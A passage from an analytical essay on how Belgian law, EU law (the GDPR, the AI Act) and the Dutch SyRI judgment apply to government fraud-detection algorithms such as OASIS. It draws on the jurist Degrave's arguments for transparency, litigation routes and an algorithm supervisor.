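The Belgian parliament has considered these ideas several times. A bill of 6 April 2021 would have required authorities to tell people the "characteristics" of an algorithm used in a decision about them. That September, the data protection authority objected in opinion 157/2021 that the transparency offered by the bill amounted to releasing source code. Degrave and her colleagues shared this concern, although she later regretted that the debate on reforming the transparency law had ignored the bill.

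An amendment of 12 June 2023 added a clause on algorithms to that reform. Degrave welcomed the amendment but criticised it for not defining decisions that "affect the citizen", for referring to AI although many algorithms don't use it, and for not specifying what the identity card must contain.

Parliament adopted the clause in the law of 12 May 2024, as Article 3/3 of the 1994 transparency law. It requires federal bodies to publish online, for four years, a document enabling citizens to understand "which algorithms (AI)" they use and how, particularly for decisions that affect citizens. The wording on algorithms is unchanged from the amendment, so none of Degrave's three points was added. The brackets around "AI" are a problem for disclosing the fraud systems, because the NSSO could say that alarms written by inspectors are not AI and leave them out, although the word "algorithms" supports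 the opposite reading.

The rest of the text is more promising. The government can specify the document's content and form by royal decree, so it could introduce the identity card without a new act. Article 3/3 also does not mention the exceptions to disclosure, which the preceding article on general information expressly preserves. An authority would have trouble justifying publishing nothing by arguing that people would game the system, though it could still describe its system without giving the formulas.

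However, the clause did not take effect with the rest of the law. Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Projet de loi modifiant la loi du 11 avril 1994* (2023), the text adopted in committee, left the clause's starting date to a royal decree. Cumuleo's *Loi du 11 avril 1994 relative à la publicité de l'administration* (1994), an unofficial consolidation up to 6 June 2024, still marks the article as future law. It is uncertain whether the government has since set a date. Until the clause takes effect, an authority that publishes nothing does not breach it, so compliance cannot be measured. In January 2025, eight months after the law passed, Degrave was still calling for a duty to publish identity cards for algorithms.

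### What EU law adds

European law may entitle individuals to more explanation than the Belgian clause does. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The customer asked how the credit agency had reached its assessment. The EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles a person in this position to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

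According to the Court, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It suggested that the agency could tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The Court's position is close to Degrave's view that people need an explanation more than the formula. It also goes further than CADA's right to an explanation, because the agency cannot refuse on the ground that no existing document contains one.

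The judgment also requires a company that claims a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in that case. The NSSO's thresholds could go through the same procedure, although keeping them secret protects public money rather than a business. But the judgment changes nothing for most employers selected by OASIS or BDAP. This right to an explanation is certain only for automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the GDPR also lets national law restrict access for the sake of inspections, as Belgium's 2018 law does.

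The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to both of Degrave's demands. Public authorities must register their use of most "high-risk" systems in an EU database. The entries include the system's name, provider and purpose, with a short description of its data and logic, but need not include political instructions. Authorities must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask what part the system played in it.

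Fraud tools fit these categories poorly. The Act does not cover software that only applies rules written entirely by people, which probably excludes the early OASIS alarms and the energy check. The NSSO's predictive models are more likely to count as AI but are not clearly high-risk. The high-risk list includes systems that authorities use to assess entitlement to benefits, or to reduce or reclaim benefits. This could cover a tool that scores claimants, but is unlikely to cover one used to find employers with unpaid contributions.

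The list also includes some profiling by law enforcement, which might cover Belgian social inspectors because they enforce a criminal code. Even then, their systems would be registered in a section of the database closed to the public. Under the Act's preamble, tax and customs systems used in administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement tools, so the self-updating customs model may not be covered.

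Degrave and her co-authors warned in 2023, when the Act was still a draft, that it would not apply immediately. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act as adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply, possibly including BDAP.

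## What does she draw from the SyRI ruling, and what could Belgian courts do?

Because the EU's AI rules are delayed, people who object to a fraud-detection system mostly have to rely on older law and go to court. Degrave's main precedent is The Hague District Court's judgment of 5 February 2020, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, which ended the Dutch government's use of System Risk Indication (SyRI).

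### How SyRI worked

SyRI linked government files to find people and companies that might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, could jointly ask the minister of social affairs to run a project. A separate agency combined their files, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and checked the records against a risk model. It then decoded the flagged records and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister issued a "risk report" for each of those cases. The report could stay on a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could request it.

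The model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and ignored anyone whose total fell below a cut-off. The government gave parliament a few examples, such as a person with several lock-up garages who registers several vehicles in a short time, but kept the actual indicators and scores secret. A decree allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, debts, pensions, housing and whether someone had to take a civic integration course.

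Degrave writes that the government created SyRI after the press revealed that Bulgarian gangs were collecting Dutch benefits. The court described a longer history, in which public bodies formed joint anti-fraud teams in 2003 and a 2005 project called Waterproof used water consumption to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the project. Waterproof closely resembles Belgium's energy checks, though Degrave does not make the comparison.

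### What the court decided

Human rights lawyers, privacy groups, a council representing benefit recipients and two writers sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

The court accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that fraud undermines support for social security, that the state should use new technology to fight fraud, and that there was a "pressing social need" for the legislation. It also found the law's purpose specific enough.

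The state told the judges that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but gave them no way to verify this, because people who knew the model could adapt their behaviour. The court assumed that SyRI did not use data mining or deep learning at the time, but noted that the law allowed both. It considered the interference with private life serious because SyRI could use a great deal of data, the state did not have to tell people about it, and a risk report significantly affected a person even if no investigation followed.

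The court found several safeguards missing:

- Outsiders could not check the indicators, their validation or the analysts' final selection, so people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report.
- No independent body reviewed a whole project beforehand. Each participant judged only whether its own data were necessary, and the minister's advisers came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud.
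- The state relied on a data protection impact assessment from before the GDPR, and did not explain why it had not made one for each project.

The court concluded that the legislation did not strike a fair balance and ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect for four of the claimants and the people they represent. One of the four, Privacy First, represents all Dutch citizens, so the ruling reaches further than this limit suggests. According to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands*, the state announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning.

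The judges did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, or whether the law was clear and foreseeable enough. They also did not decide whether SyRI breached other articles of the GDPR or the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. Degrave's main arguments against OASIS concern the first two questions, so the judgment supports them less directly than its outcome suggests.

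### What Degrave reads into it

Degrave finds it remarkable that the court looked beyond personal data. A risk model contains rules and scores rather than facts about a particular person, so data protection law does not treat it as personal data. Yet the court found a breach of Article 8 partly because the model was secret. Degrave concludes that keeping risk models, indicators and types of algorithm secret violates the Convention. She also hopes that people will soon be able to challenge an authority's algorithm directly, without appealing a decision based on it.

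Her conclusion about secrecy is too strong. The court required insight into the model "or at least" legal safeguards to compensate for the lack of it, so a government could keep a model secret if, for example, an independent body checked it. The court also refused to order the state to disclose the models from two projects. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, criticise the court's reasoning because it legitimises secrecy by treating it as a defect that safeguards can repair.

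Degrave's argument is stronger on direct challenges. The SyRI claimants could challenge the system without first being fined or losing a benefit. However, the judges reviewed the legislation and never saw the algorithm. To review the algorithm directly, a court or an expert it appoints would have to examine the model.

Scholars disagree about how far the judgment reaches. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Van Bekkum (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, argue that the judgment offers little guidance on automated fraud detection in general, because it is limited to the circumstances of the case. Rachovitsa and Johann, in *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI*, conclude more broadly that digital welfare programmes are likely to fall short of basic requirements of legality. The narrow reading fits the text better. The court said that risk profiles do not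 in themselves breach Article 8, and it distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which authorities had exchanged limited data and used objectively justified profiles.

Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*, written from the campaigners' side, reports that the ruling also led the Dutch employment agency to begin reviewing its fraud systems and many municipal councils to question local ones.

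The judgment does not bind Belgian courts, but they apply the same Article 8 and may find the reasoning persuasive. They could also avoid a criticism made by Appelman and colleagues, who object that the Dutch court interpreted the Convention through principles from the GDPR, which belongs to a separate legal order. Degrave explains that the Belgian Constitutional Court already reads the Convention and the Constitution together and uses the GDPR to work out what a statute must contain. It can also strike down a statute for breaching the Constitution, which Dutch courts may not do. A Belgian ruling could therefore start with whether the law is clear enough, which the Dutch judges left open.

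### Are the similarities with OASIS "obvious"?

Degrave calls the similarities between OASIS and SyRI "obvious" but does not compare the two systems point by point.

| | SyRI | OASIS |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 17 categories covering most areas of life | Nine known feeds, mainly on jobs, companies and VAT |
| Main targets | Residents of selected districts | Employers, with some extension to claimants |
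| Method | Predetermined indicators, scores and a cut-off | Alarms based on inspectors' expertise, at least at first |
| Legal basis | Law in force from 2014, with a decree listing the data | No statute until 2018, then "all data necessary" |
| Secrecy | A few examples public; indicators, scores and data used secret | Some alarms public; formulas withheld |
| Neighbourhoods | Only "problem districts" | Degrave says only that targeting "cannot be ruled out" |

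The comparison works best for the law, which is weaker for OASIS than for SyRI. The Dutch decree had a complete list of data categories, and the court still found it hard to imagine any personal data that SyRI could not use. Article 5bis of the Belgian law has no such list. The Dutch government also had to announce each project in its official gazette, and it had an impact assessment, though an old one. The NSSO said that none existed for OASIS or BDAP.

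Belgium does better on independent review. Its Information Security Committee examines many data transfers in advance, and the lack of such a body counted heavily against SyRI. The Belgian state could present the committee as a compensating safeguard. But critics have questioned the committee's independence. The Dutch court also wanted someone to assess all the linked files together, which is difficult for a committee that rules on individual transfers.

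The comparison between SyRI and OASIS is weakest when it comes to whom they screened. SyRI screened the residents of whole districts. Degrave quotes Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, who compared this to fraud inspectors knocking on every door in an area. OASIS mainly screened employers in sectors such as construction, and a company's unpaid contributions have much less to do with private life than a household's debts and benefits.

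Belgium's energy checks are closer to SyRI in this respect because they affect people on benefits. But they use little data, and the law states the threshold. They look more like the limited checks that the Dutch court distinguished from SyRI, so the judgment may be of little use against them.

### How a risk model can discriminate

Degrave fears that OASIS may contain racist, sexist or anti-poor bias, since developers make choices, consciously or not, that favour some groups over others. The Hague court was similarly concerned that SyRI might inadvertently make links based on low socio-economic status or an immigration background. It found a risk of discrimination rather than actual discrimination, because nobody could examine the model. It also said that using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily unlawful.

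The claimants argued that this kind of targeting confirms itself. Suppose 2 per cent of households commit fraud in each of two districts, and inspectors check 1,000 households in the first and 100 in the second. They will find about 20 cases in the first and two in the second. If analysts use these totals without correcting for the number of checks, the first district looks ten times as fraudulent and gets even more inspections.

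The same could happen in Belgium with industries instead of districts. If inspection results fed back into the OASIS scenarios, as the Data Mentalist project intended, an industry that inspectors visit often could look riskier than it is. If many of its employers or workers belong to an ethnic minority, this could result in indirect discrimination. No public evidence shows whether this has happened.

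Transparency alone would not solve the problem. Appelman and colleagues worry that if courts treat discrimination as a matter of transparency and safeguards, people may think it has a technical solution. Publishing SyRI's model would not have settled whether the government should screen only poor districts.

### Scandals in three countries

Degrave draws her most serious warning from a different Dutch system, which the tax administration used for childcare benefits. She does not always distinguish it from SyRI in her writing. In 2020 she compared OASIS with SyRI, but in 2023 she and her colleagues asked whether a system "identical" to the childcare one was operating in Belgium, and answered with OASIS.

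Degrave writes that the childcare algorithm treated parents with dual nationality or foreign-sounding names as a risk. Between 2013 and 2019, the authorities made parents repay money they had been entitled to. Families lost their homes, and 1,675 children were taken into care. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government fell in January 2021.

Degrave writes in her 2025 text that 26,000 parents repaid up to 10,000 euros, while her 2023 article gives 25,000 to 35,000 victims and demands for several tens of thousands of euros. The victim counts are compatible, but the amounts conflict, so 10,000 euros is not a reliable maximum.

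The scandal shows that human involvement may protect people very little, though it does not show that OASIS discriminates. According to Degrave and her co-authors, officials blindly followed the algorithm and kept demanding more proof that parents could not provide. An inspector who trusts an OASIS alert too much could make the same mistake, although a Belgian inspection has to establish the fraud before any penalty.

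Degrave mentions the other two cases only briefly. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated supposed welfare debts by averaging people's annual income over shorter periods, which gave wrong results for people with irregular work. The scheme is a better warning about automatic benefit decisions than about choosing whom to inspect.

The French case is closer to her subject, since the family benefits fund uses its algorithm to select recipients for checks. Degrave wrote in January 2025 that opponents were challenging the algorithm in court, and described the case as still pending that autumn. She says the algorithm is "deemed discriminatory", but this was the challengers' claim, and the court had not yet ruled on it.

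### Routes to a Belgian court

Degrave wrote her 2024 chapter partly to persuade Belgian lawyers to use data protection arguments more often. The most powerful option is to ask the Constitutional Court to annul a law, as seventeen associations have done with Brussels legislation on online public services. But applicants normally have only six months from a law's publication, so the deadline for Article 5bis passed in 2019. A judge hearing another case can still ask the Constitutional Court whether the article is valid. Opponents of OASIS or BDAP therefore need a suitable case, such as one in which an employer or claimant contests a penalty that began with an alert.

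The Council of State can annul administrative acts, as it did in June 2024 with the Information Security Committee's decision on health data. But it is hard to find the right decision before the deadline, which is generally 60 days. Degrave counted 734 committee decisions since 2018, on a website that users cannot search by keyword or type.

People can also raise data protection in ordinary disputes. In 2010, the Brussels labour court heard the case of a man whose welfare office had refused him income support because documents were missing. The office could have obtained most of them through the Crossroads Bank, so the court held that he had not failed to cooperate and awarded him the benefit. In 2006, the Liège labour court ruled for a pensioner whom the pensions office had accused of not reporting his wife's death. He had told his municipality, and the office had access to the National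 Register.

In both cases, the state's data network helped the citizen, because an authority that can look up a fact must not blame someone for failing to supply it. This could help a claimant who is accused, after an alert, of hiding something the administration already knew. It would help less if the inspector then found real fraud, because Belgian courts do not automatically exclude unlawfully obtained evidence.

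People can also complain to the data protection authority. In 2020 its litigation chamber upheld a driver's complaint against a parking company that had looked up her details the day after the offence, before her time to pay had run out. A court later annulled the fine on the bailiff involved, saying a reprimand was enough.

None of these examples directly tests OASIS or BDAP, and it is unclear whether the health data in the 2024 case were connected to BDAP.

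### A supervisor and a "crash test"

Court cases usually come after the damage, so Degrave also wants checks before and during the use of an algorithm. In 2023, Degrave and colleagues supported a Belgian supervisory body for algorithms that would work alongside the data protection authority. Their model was the Dutch supervisor set up after the childcare scandal. Since early 2023, that supervisor has been responsible for ensuring that public systems respect human rights and appear in a public register. The Belgian Senate voted for a resolution on such a body in February 2023, but the resolution did not itself create the body.

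A supervisor could do the confidential testing that would let the NSSO keep its thresholds secret. This might provide the compensating safeguard that the Dutch court found missing. The supervisor would need its own experts, the power to stop a system, and members from outside the administrations that use the algorithms.

Before adopting any digital tool, Degrave says, the state should put it through a three-stage "crash test":

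- **Why:** what is the tool for, and is there evidence for claims such as "digital saves money"?
- **How:** does it achieve its aim, and could another method do so with less harm?
- **Law:** has parliament debated it and set clear rules that people can challenge in court?

The energy checks do fairly well on the third question, because the law specifies the threshold and the data. They do worse on the second unless the government can show how often unusual consumption is due to a false address and how many poor households the checks wrongly flag. OASIS would do poorly on both questions.

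Most of Degrave's test restates existing law on proportionality and legality, but it is stricter about evidence because it would require the state to prove in advance that a system is effective. In The Hague, the claimants argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results, and the court replied that the state did not have to provide such proof.
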